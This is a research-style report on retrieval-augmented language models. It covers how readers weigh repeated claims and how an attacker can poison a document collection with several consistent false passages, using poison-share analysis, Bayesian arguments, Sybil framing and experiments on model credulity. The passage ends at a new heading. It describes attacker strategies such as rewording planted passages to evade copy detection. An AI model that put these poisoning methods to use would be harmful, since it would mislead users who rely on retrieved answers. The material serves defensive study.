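# Reliance on repeated claims in retrieval-augmented language models, and poisoning with several consistent false passages

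## Background: how a model answers from retrieved passages, and why passages disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages fetched from a document collection. The collection may be Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web, and it can supply facts that the model never learned in training. Search assistants such as Google's AI Overviews and the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way.

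Retrieved passages often disagree, and language models tend to accept claims that several passages repeat. This is sound when the passages come from people who each found out the same thing separately, but not when they are copies of a single report. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate that an attacker can also exploit this tendency by planting several false passages for one question.

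### From question to answer

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined a trained language model of 400 million parameters with a searchable index of Wikipedia. Researchers call the information a model stores during training its parametric knowledge. The system's operators could replace the index when the world changed, without retraining the model.

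A user might ask a retrieval-augmented system, "In what year was Michael Jordan born?" (adapted from an example in Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*). Before the question arrives, the operator cuts the collection of documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A program called the retriever then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and keeps the top k, called the retrieved set. A language model, called the reader, receives the question and the retrieved set and writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues used a k of 5 or 10 during training.

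Older retrievers measure similarity by shared keywords. The approach that dominates today compares meanings instead, and Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed that it could work on its own. One neural network, E_Q, turns the question q into a list of 768 numbers. Another, E_P, does the same for each passage p. The similarity is the dot product of the two lists:

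$$sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

Training raises this score for passages that answer the question and lowers it for others. The retriever can then match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about its "villain", which a keyword search would probably miss. On a set of real Google queries, at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for keyword matching.

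The retrieval score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. A passage that gives Jordan's birth year as 1998 can score as high as one that gives 1963.

Systems have grown more elaborate since 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes retrievers that combine keyword and meaning-based rankings, rerankers that reorder the candidates before the reader gets them, and agents that decide what to search for and when to stop. In the final step, the system by default simply pastes the passages into the reader's prompt.

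The original design treated repetition more explicitly than that. In one version, the reader worked through each passage separately and the system added up the results. The probability of an answer y to a question x was

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in top\text{-}k} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)$$

Here z runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to the passage, and the second is the probability of the answer when the reader has only that passage. The formula therefore counts repetition. Suppose five passages have equal weight, three support 1998 and two support 1963, and the reader gives the same high probability to whichever answer each passage supports. Then 1998 gets the higher total, whether its three passages are separate findings or copies of one page. A reader that gets all the passages in a single prompt does not explicitly compute this sum, so only experiments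 can show how much repetition affects its answer.

The retrieved passages do not wholly determine the answer. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer.

### What the attacker can do

This report assumes an attacker who can add passages to the collection but cannot change the existing passages or the model. Two recent attack papers, *InceptionRAG* (2026) and *ToxicRAG* (2026), describe these limits in nearly the same terms. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker also cannot change the retriever or the user's question.

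In the attack Zou and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses target questions and a false answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. The attacker then adds N false passages per question to the collection, but cannot read the collection or try out questions on the reader. Zou and colleagues consider both an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever, and one who does not.

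A poisoned passage is a planted false passage, and the poison share is the fraction of the retrieved set that is poisoned. If N is 3 and all three poisoned passages reach a retrieved set of k = 5, the poison share is 60%. The attack success rate is the fraction of targeted questions for which the reader gives the attacker's chosen answer. In coordinated poisoning, several planted passages support the same false answer. *GuardRAG* (2026), a paper on defences, assumes coordinated poisoning in its threat model, in which the attacker writes the passages to support one another.

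Whether an attacker could realistically add text depends on the collection. *InceptionRAG* points to public websites and community-maintained knowledge bases, where almost anyone can contribute. Zou and colleagues also mention fake news, malicious websites and disloyal employees with access to a company's files, and they cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. *ToxicRAG* leaves open whether any particular system grants such access. Researchers have concentrated on this route. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 64 papers that mainly present attacks, and 42 of them present attacks that corrupt the stored knowledge before retrieval. Some of the 42 assume a stronger attacker, who edits existing documents or tampers with the retriever's training.

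A poisoned passage, as the term is used here, contains false evidence, whereas a prompt injection contains an instruction to the model, such as a command to output "Tim Cook" whenever the question is asked. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both. However, a filter that looks for commands would not detect a passage that only states a false fact.

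### Repetition, agreement and corroboration

A claim is repeated when it appears in more than one retrieved passage, whatever the reason. For example, three of the five passages might state that Jordan was born in 1963. Passages agree on a question when they support the same answer, even if they make different claims. A passage that gives Jordan's age as 21 at the end of 1984 agrees with the other three, although it doesn't mention 1963.

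Corroboration is support from sources that obtained their information separately. If one reporter checked a birth record and another asked the family, their reports corroborate each other. If the second reporter copied the first, the second report depends on the first (source dependence) and adds almost no evidence. Repetition and agreement are visible in the passages themselves, but corroboration depends on how the passages were produced, which their wording may not reveal.

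Copying is common enough that the distinction matters even without an attacker. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a copy detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the links in a labelled sample came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share of copies is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the corpus and many of their near-copies were not among them.

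Search assistants pass this duplication on to their users. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. They found that 33.2% cited several web addresses that traced back to the same origin, or "evidence root". They call this false corroboration. All 256 answers had passed an automatic check for correctness, so a test that scored only the final answer would have missed the problem.

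Metales and colleagues use "corroboration" differently, to mean that the claim itself is true. Independent reporting and truth should be kept distinct, since reporters who work separately can all be wrong. Their paper also defines collusion, a harder case than copying, in which distinct outlets coordinate on the same false claim without copying one another, so they only appear independent. Coordinated poisoning has this structure, with one author behind all the outlets.

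### Five reasons for disagreement

In Wang and colleagues' example, the passages contain three different birth years for the name Michael Jordan. The basketball player was born in 1963, and Michael I. Jordan, a professor, was born in 1956. The researchers made up the third year, 1998, and planted it. A good answer gives the first two years, explains whose they are, and leaves out 1998.

The right response to a disagreement between passages depends on its cause. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) list causes and describe how a person would normally answer in each case. Their misinformation category covers anything false. Dividing it into deliberate and accidental falsehoods gives five causes in all.

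| Cause | Example | What a good reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Planted falsehood | A poisoned passage puts the basketball player's birth in 1998. | Disregards the passage and answers from reliable ones. |
| Honest error | A page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of a television season that began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. | Gives the correct date and does not try to reconcile it with the wrong one. |
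| Outdated fact | Pages of different ages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage. | Gives the most recent figure, perhaps noting that others are older. |
| Ambiguous question | "CI" in police work can mean confidential informant or circle inspector. | Gives each valid answer and explains what it refers to. |
| Contested matter | Medical sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes. | Sets out the positions neutrally. |

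A question with more than one correct answer, like the one about Michael Jordan, is called a multi-answer question. It is the easiest case to confuse with poisoning, because in both cases some passages support one answer and some support another. A model that treats the disagreement as poisoning may discard the correct answer about the professor, while one that treats it as ambiguity may present the false birth year, 1998, as that of a third Michael Jordan.

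A model should give the same answer whether a false passage was planted or written in error, but the two kinds of falsehood tend to differ in how often they are repeated. An honest error usually appears on only one page unless other pages copy it, whereas an attacker who can add N passages can repeat the same falsehood in all of them, worded differently each time.

Medical sources often disagree without anyone lying. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) took questions from Australian consumer leaflets on medicines and retrieved research abstracts from different years to answer them. It concluded that similarity between question and passage is not enough for reliable medical answers, because outdated and contradictory findings also match the question. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) used handbooks from several institutions to answer real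 questions from transplant patients. The answers differed between handbooks, so a patient's advice could depend on which one the retriever picked.

Deliberate falsehood may be the rarest cause of disagreement between passages in ordinary search. Cattan and colleagues had experts label 458 search queries, each with about nine results. The experts found no conflict in 161 cases, compatible answers to an ambiguous or underspecified question in 115, conflicting opinions or research in another 115, and outdated information in 62. Only 5 involved misinformation, deliberate or not. The researchers had picked queries that were prone to conflict, so these are not the rates for everyday searches, and they suspect that search engines had already pushed most bad pages out of the top ten. Still, treating every disagreement as sabotage would have been wrong for at least 292 of the 297 queries whose sources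 differed. These figures don't show how common misinformation is in a collection that someone has chosen to attack.

Telling a model why passages disagree improves its answers. When Cattan and colleagues told models the correct type of conflict, the share of answers that handled it appropriately rose by 24 percentage points on average. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test with one model and found a smaller gain, of 7.4 or 5.7 points depending on which automatic judge scored the answers. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because their judges gave higher scores even to answers written without the conflict type.

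Working out from the passages why they disagree is the difficult part. The best model in Cattan and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the cause correctly for 65.3% of queries. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.0% in Khatri and colleagues' test. They also took 96 queries on which the sources had agreed and rewrote one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected misinformation in 52.1% of these cases, and also reported it in 3.1% of the unaltered versions. This was a mild form of poisoning because only one source per query was altered. When an attacker plants several passages that agree, the false answer no longer stands out as the exception.

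The context around conflicting answers sometimes explains why they differ. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the short excerpts on a results page give 1933, 1937 and 1955, and the full articles show that these years refer to different events in the company's history. But a 100-word passage may omit such context, and an attacker can write false context.

In the earlier example, three retrieved passages give 1998 and two give 1963. One attacker may have written all three passages for 1998, or one page may have had the wrong year and two others copied it. There may also be a younger Michael Jordan, in which case the right answer includes both years. The count is three to two in each case, and a reader model given only the text has to infer which case it faces from this pattern of agreement and any clues in the wording.

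## When agreement between sources is evidence

Whether three passages should persuade a reader more than one depends on how they came to agree. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the difference. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before the reader sees any passage, and each source is right 70% of the time.

### Independent sources and copies

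If the claim is true, n independent sources will all affirm it with probability 0.7ⁿ. If it is false, they will all wrongly affirm it with probability 0.3ⁿ. The two cases were equally likely at the start, so once n sources have affirmed the claim, the belief in it should be

$$P(\text{true} \mid n \text{ agree}) = \frac{0.7^n}{0.7^n + 0.3^n}$$

The probability that the claim is true is 0.70 with one source, 0.93 with three agreeing sources and 0.99 with five. Each additional agreeing source multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

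Suppose that two of the three passages are copies of the third. The copies affirm whatever the original affirms, so all three affirm the claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Belief in the claim stays at 0.70, however many copies are added. Reader models often fail to distinguish copies from independent passages.

A source that discusses an earlier report can still add its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues told their automatic evaluator to count such an analysis as a separate source if it adds its own checks rather than merely paraphrasing the original.

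Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because sources that err separately will seldom make the same error. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, calculate how much weight a rational recipient should give one report. If the source is right with probability r and its errors fall evenly on m possible wrong answers, its report multiplies the odds of its answer over any particular rival by m × r/(1 − r). With r = 0.7, that factor is about 23 when there are ten wrong answers and 2.3 for a yes/no claim. If all the answers start out equally likely, two independent sources that agree raise belief in their answer to 0.98 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. Many honest sources may repeat a popular misconception or an outdated figure, and their agreement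 is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

When sources disagree, we need a rule about majorities, and the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two options, that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches one.

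How much to trust a particular majority depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

When each adviser is right with probability p = 0.7, the majority among fourteen is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. That two-vote lead is exactly as strong evidence as two sources agreeing and none disagreeing.

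The same formula applies to the Michael Jordan example, in which three passages gave 1998 and two gave 1963. If these are the only possible years and all five passages are independent, belief in 1998 should be 0.70, the same as after a single passage giving that year. If the three passages for 1998 are copies of one page, they count as one passage against two independent ones for 1963, and belief in 1998 drops to 0.30, even though most of the passages give that year.

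Voters who don't influence one another may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes also correlate votes. For example, two jurors who never speak will still err together if the same witness misled both. Votes can be made independent by considering only cases with the same shared evidence, but in some of those cases the evidence will mislead, making each voter more likely wrong than right. Under a version of the theorem that allows for such cases, larger groups still do better, as long as evidence that helps voters to a given degree is more common than evidence that misleads them to the same degree. But if the shared evidence misleads in 10% of cases and helps in the rest, even an infinitely large group will be wrong 10% of the time.

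Most real sources fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. *Odds Law* expresses this as an effective number of voters. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the correlation between any two votes is γ, the vote share of n voters is only as stable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Five passages with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7, and no number of further passages with that correlation would be worth more than two. The formula measures how much the vote share fluctuates, so it does not directly give the probability that the majority is right.

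Language models violate the independence condition when they vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the shortfall may come from weak models outvoting a strong one, which can happen even when errors are independent, so the 87% figure is more direct evidence of shared mistakes.

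### When one attacker may control every passage

Extra passages add no evidence for a claim when they are copies, and an attacker can make them count against it. We can extend the earlier example with a 5% chance that a single attacker controls all n passages and makes them all give the false answer. In the other 95% of cases, the sources are honest and independent, as before.

If the claim is true, unanimous support for it can only come from honest sources, with probability 0.95 × 0.7ⁿ. If it is false, unanimous support can come from honest sources that all err or from the attacker, who produces it every time. Belief after unanimous agreement is therefore

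$$P(\text{true} \mid n \text{ agree}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.7^n}{0.95 \times 0.7^n + 0.95 \times 0.3^n + 0.05}$$

The table compares this with the case of no attacker, and with a smaller chance of attack.

| Passages, all in agreement | No attacker | 1% chance of attack | 5% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

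With a 5% chance of attack, belief in the claim peaks at three agreeing passages and then falls. By nine passages, the claim is more likely false than true, because honest sources with a 30% error rate rarely all agree. Even when the claim is true, ten honest sources all affirm it less than 3% of the time, whereas an attacker's ten passages always do. Seeing ten unanimous passages therefore raises the probability of an attack from 5% to 65%. If the initial chance of attack is 1%, belief still falls, but it peaks later, at five passages.

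These figures depend on the attacker controlling the whole retrieved set, a poison share of 100%. If the attacker can plant only three of the ten passages, all ten can support a false claim only if the seven honest sources are also wrong, so unanimous agreement raises belief in a claim to more than 0.99. Unanimity is a warning sign only if one party could plausibly have supplied all the passages.

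The attacker in this example is also careless. A more careful one who controls all ten passages could have each give the correct answer 30% of the time, so that they disagree about as often as honest sources do. The vote count would then not reveal the attack, and a rule that distrusts unanimity would not stop it. A seven-to-three majority would justify a belief of 0.92, compared with 0.97 if attacks were impossible, and no majority, however large, could justify more than 0.95.

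Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect for accidental failures. In one example, a police line-up has a 1% chance of being so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They find a precedent in the Talmud, under which a defendant went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin condemned him. In their model a failed line-up is uninformative, so the probability of guilt falls back towards 0.5 as unanimous witnesses accumulate. With a deliberate attacker, who always pushes the false answer, the probability that the answer is true falls towards zero instead.

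### One party posing as many

In computer security, inventing supporters is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers networks that give the same task to several remote computers so that one dishonest machine cannot spoil the result. The network recognizes these computers only by identities, such as account names or cryptographic keys, and has no direct way to check which identities belong to the same machine. One party can therefore present many identities and control enough copies of the task to spoil the result.

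One defence is to make every identity prove that it has resources of its own, for instance by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest machine the network must admit can still pass as ten machines. If the network does not test all identities at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of fakes. Douceur concluded that a large open network cannot realistically prevent the attack without a trusted authority that ties identities to distinct parties.

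In a retrieved set, the passages correspond to identities and their authors to the parties behind them. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) makes this link explicit. In one of its tests, six of the ten passages given to the reader come from the attacker. Posing as many parties is also getting easier. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of AI agents can fabricate a consensus with little effort. A company whose staff must log in to edit its files has something close to Douceur's trusted authority and can count authors. On the open web, a system could count domains instead of passages, but an attacker could still get another vote for the price of another domain.

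### Shared errors as a sign of copying

Even when nobody certifies who is behind each source, the contents may reveal copying. Researchers in data integration, which merges conflicting databases, call the task of finding the correct values "truth discovery". Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, accounted for dependence between sources in this task. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources will often share true answers without any contact but will rarely share the same false one. Shared false answers therefore suggest copying, which is why teachers suspect it when two pupils hand in identical mistakes.

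They compare two sources across many items and count the true values they share (t), the false values they share (f) and the items on which they differ (d). The probability that one source depends on the other is

$$\left[1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{cm+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{d}\right]^{-1}$$

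Here α is the probability of dependence before any comparison, ε is the error rate of independent values, c is the share of a copier's values that it copies, and m is the number of possible false values per item. In their test on real data, the researchers set these to 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 100. With those settings, each shared true value multiplies the odds of dependence by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by 5. Two sources that share five true values and nothing else have a 38% probability of dependence. If one of the five is false, the probability is over 99%. Shared errors are much weaker evidence when fewer false values are possible. With only two, a shared error multiplies the odds by about 8.

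This method is circular because finding the copiers requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires knowing which sources are copiers. Dong and colleagues' algorithm alternates between the two steps until its answers settle, giving copied values less weight in the vote. They tested it on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 books whose covers the researchers could check, a plain majority vote found the correct authors 71% of the time. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also estimating each store's accuracy raised it to 87%. In a simulation with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than the plain vote, because copied errors made the copiers look reliable.

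The researchers also simulated groups of falsifiers who tried to overturn a true value held by some of 25 other sources. When the falsifiers copied all their data from a ringleader, even 1,000 failed. When they copied only half of their other data and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the ringleader gave correct values for everything except the target and the others copied 80% of its data. A group using this last strategy needed over 700 members to falsify five values at once.

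An attacker who plants passages in a document collection can leave a detector even less to compare. Copying is detectable because copiers inherit mistakes they don't know about, such as a misspelled name or a missing co-author. An attacker who writes every passage afresh can get the surrounding facts right and vary the details, so that the only shared error is the false answer. A detector can't count that as an error without already knowing the correct answer. Each passage may also be the only thing its supposed source has published, which leaves no longer record to examine. Comparing the wording is no substitute, because a language model can easily reword a text. When several such passages agree on one of a hundred possible answers, either the answer is probably true or the passages have a common origin, and their agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

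## How strongly readers follow repeated claims

Passages that agree may share an origin, so it matters how a reader model treats repetition by default. Researchers first studied whether models follow the majority. According to the review in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), Xie and colleagues (2024) and Jin and colleagues (2024) both found that language models tend to side with the majority when passages conflict. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) had found that models favour the passages most relevant to the question. These early results do not show whether models respond to the number of sources or to the amount of repeated text, because the claim that most passages support is normally also the one that appears most often.

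### Repeated text and additional sources

Schuster and colleagues separated the two possibilities in a test of 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They started from tables describing 373 people, buildings, organisations and other entities, all invented so that the models could have no parametric knowledge of them. They changed one value at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of tables that contradict each other on that value. Each model received both tables and a question about the disputed value, and had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, and ran every pair in both orders because models often favour one position.

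They then named an invented source for each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media account. Their source preference metric is the change in the probability of answer A once the sources appear:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when a government agency backs A and a social media account backs B. Its preference for the agency is the difference, 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any leaning towards A that doesn't come from the sources. When one table supported each answer, the models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media accounts last.

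To test repetition, the researchers set a government agency against social media accounts and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table shows how far each change moved the source preference, on average, from its value when each side had one table.

| What supports the social media claim | Copies of the table | Accounts named | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
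| Two accounts named above a single table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table given twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |

All 13 models favoured the social media claim over the government's whenever the table appeared twice, but the models still favoured the government's claim when two accounts shared one table.

Two accounts make the same claim in both of the first two conditions, so the evidence is the same, but the shift was more than five times as large when the table appeared twice. In the third condition, the second copy adds no evidence, yet it moved the models almost as far as a second account with its own copy did. The models responded mainly to repeated text and only slightly to the number of sources. The layout may explain part of the difference, because the second account adds only a few words to the header of the shared table.

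Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking of sources. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so these results don't show how they would behave if they could.

Models can give a claim more weight even when no text is repeated. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words either as one record or as four records of 40 words. When all the words came from a single document, splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 points, depending on the model and the dataset. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record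 lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. The effect was in the same direction in a control that kept the number of headers and the total length equal.

The number of records influenced these models, regardless of where the records came from. In retrieval, the operator decides where to split documents into passages, so one long false page could count as several supporting passages if the retriever returns several pieces of it.

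According to Liu and colleagues, Ross and colleagues (2026) found that when sources didn't disagree, duplicates and paraphrases barely improved the accuracy of answers about invented facts, while diverse documents improved it a lot.

### Paraphrases against distinct documents

An attacker is more likely to reword a claim than to paste it twice. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested rewording on real web text. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?", and 15,058 paragraphs from web searches. Each question has about nine paragraphs on average, split almost evenly between yes and no.

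With all the paragraphs for a question in the prompt, four models agreed with the majority of them on 68% to 73% of questions. These figures can overstate how often the models follow the majority, because a model's answer may match it before the model reads anything. Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 69% of questions, but the documents changed its answer on only 12%, so its answer must already have matched the majority on at least 57%.

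A second experiment measures the effect of documents more directly. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade gave the model only documents that opposed its initial answer, adding them one at a time until the answer flipped. The documents were distinct in one condition and GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single document in the other. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changed, and the flip threshold is the average number of documents needed to change it.

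| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrases | Threshold, distinct | Threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (small version) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The two measures seem to conflict on whether paraphrases were more persuasive. Paraphrases changed more answers in every model, but it took more of them to change an answer.

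The threshold, however, averages only over questions where the answer flipped. If paraphrases also flip some answers that distinct documents never flip, and flip them late, those answers raise the average. Suppose 62.9% of Llama's answers flipped equally fast in both conditions. The other 6.9%, which only paraphrases flipped, would then need about five paraphrases on average to raise the threshold from 1.27 to 1.67. There was also a real difference with one or two documents, when distinct ones changed Llama's answer more often than paraphrases did. Paraphrases overtook them only as more documents were added.

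The flip rate may also have been higher for paraphrases because the distinct documents ran out sooner. The web searches had found fewer than five documents per side on average, while the test allowed up to ten, so more paraphrases could be added after the distinct documents had run out. The higher flip rate therefore does not prove that a paraphrase is more persuasive than a distinct document. This hardly matters for an attacker, since independent support for a false claim is hard to find.

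The models changed their answers much less often when the prompt already contained one document on each side. In that setting, distinct documents had more effect than paraphrases on Llama 3.1 70B, but paraphrases still had more effect in some of the tests with smaller models. A retrieved set with both true and poisoned passages is closer to this setting than to the one-sided test.

Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the probability of a "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. But the prompt asked for reasoning only after the models had answered, so the test does not measure the effect of reasoning first. When asked which document's removal would change its answer most, Llama named the right document on only 26% of questions.

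### Copies of one news report

Both experiments measured how models choose between competing answers. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales and colleagues tested the simpler case in which every report supports the same claim. They showed four models one or more reports from invented news outlets, then asked them to judge claims about invented people as true or false. In some conditions the reports were identical, and in some a note said that they were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

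| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with note | 10 copies with note | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 51% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 57% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

By Bayes' rule, copies of a report should not change belief any further after the first report. The two smaller models departed furthest from this, and two extra copies raised Llama 3.2's acceptance more than tenfold. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance only slightly. The rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance, from 64% to 76%, was not statistically significant.

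When the models could answer "unsure" as well as "true" or "false", phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies, so the forced choice between true and false does not explain the effect. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which suggests that their answers depended almost entirely on the reports. Parametric knowledge gave some protection, but three copies still led phi4 and the two Gemini models to accept between 16% and 31% of claims that contradicted facts they knew, compared with 6% or 7% when they saw no report.

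The provenance note, which described the three reports as coming from one source, had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced acceptance to zero, when acceptance should have returned to 64%, the level for one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected all the true claims that came with the note, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than a correction to the number of sources. A false note describing the copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

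Different wording strongly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every false claim when three outlets worded it differently. In honest news, varied wording is some evidence that reporters worked separately, but an attacker can easily vary the wording of a false claim.

#### Why acceptance fell at ten copies

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Belief also peaked at three agreeing passages in the earlier calculation with a 5% chance of attack, but this may be a coincidence, because more ordinary causes explain part of the drop. Llama 3.2 accepted only 40% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so a longer prompt alone could account for its result. Prompt length made no difference for phi4, but some of its answers to the ten-copy prompts reached the length limit before giving a verdict, and the researchers counted these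 as rejections. Excluding them raises its acceptance from 50% to 61%, still well below the 90% for three copies.

Another result fits the idea that identical text can count against a claim. When the three copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three rival news organisations would not normally publish the same words, but the experiment cannot show whether the models' answers depended on that.

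#### An unresolved difference between the experiments

When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. The number of outlets clearly mattered for these two models. But in Schuster and colleagues' test, repetition by a single account influenced every model, including the same 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

The difference may come from the tasks. Schuster and colleagues measured probabilities when a model had to choose between two conflicting tables, so even a small shift towards one table was visible. Metales and colleagues recorded yes-or-no verdicts on a claim that nothing in the prompt contradicted, and a model could reject the claim if it had too little support. Neither experiment tests this explanation, so for now the finding that models respond to repeated text more than to the number of sources applies most safely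 to choices between conflicting answers.

### The comparison with people

People are also more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, an effect known as the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues see their repetition result as its counterpart in language models. In the psychological studies they cite, a single repetition made both true and false statements seem more accurate, and the effect could outweigh the credibility of the source. The models likewise stopped favoring the government's claim after the social media claim was repeated once.

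The closest human parallel is correlation neglect, in which people treat related reports as independent. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) described a similar "illusion of consensus", a failure to distinguish true consensus from false. The illusory truth effect is a looser parallel. Psychologists usually explain it by familiarity: a statement seen earlier is easier to process later, and people mistake that ease for truth. A language model, however, receives all the copies in a single prompt.

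Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that people use the information in front of them quite accurately but pay little attention to where it came from, and that language models have the same weakness because nothing in their design checks the origin or validity of the text they process. They list susceptibility to redundant information as one of five symptoms of this weakness, and expect the symptoms to vary between models. Their theory would explain why a reader might summarise five passages correctly but still count five copies as five sources. Experiments are needed to show whether models use information about origin when they have it.

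### Newer models with the origin stated

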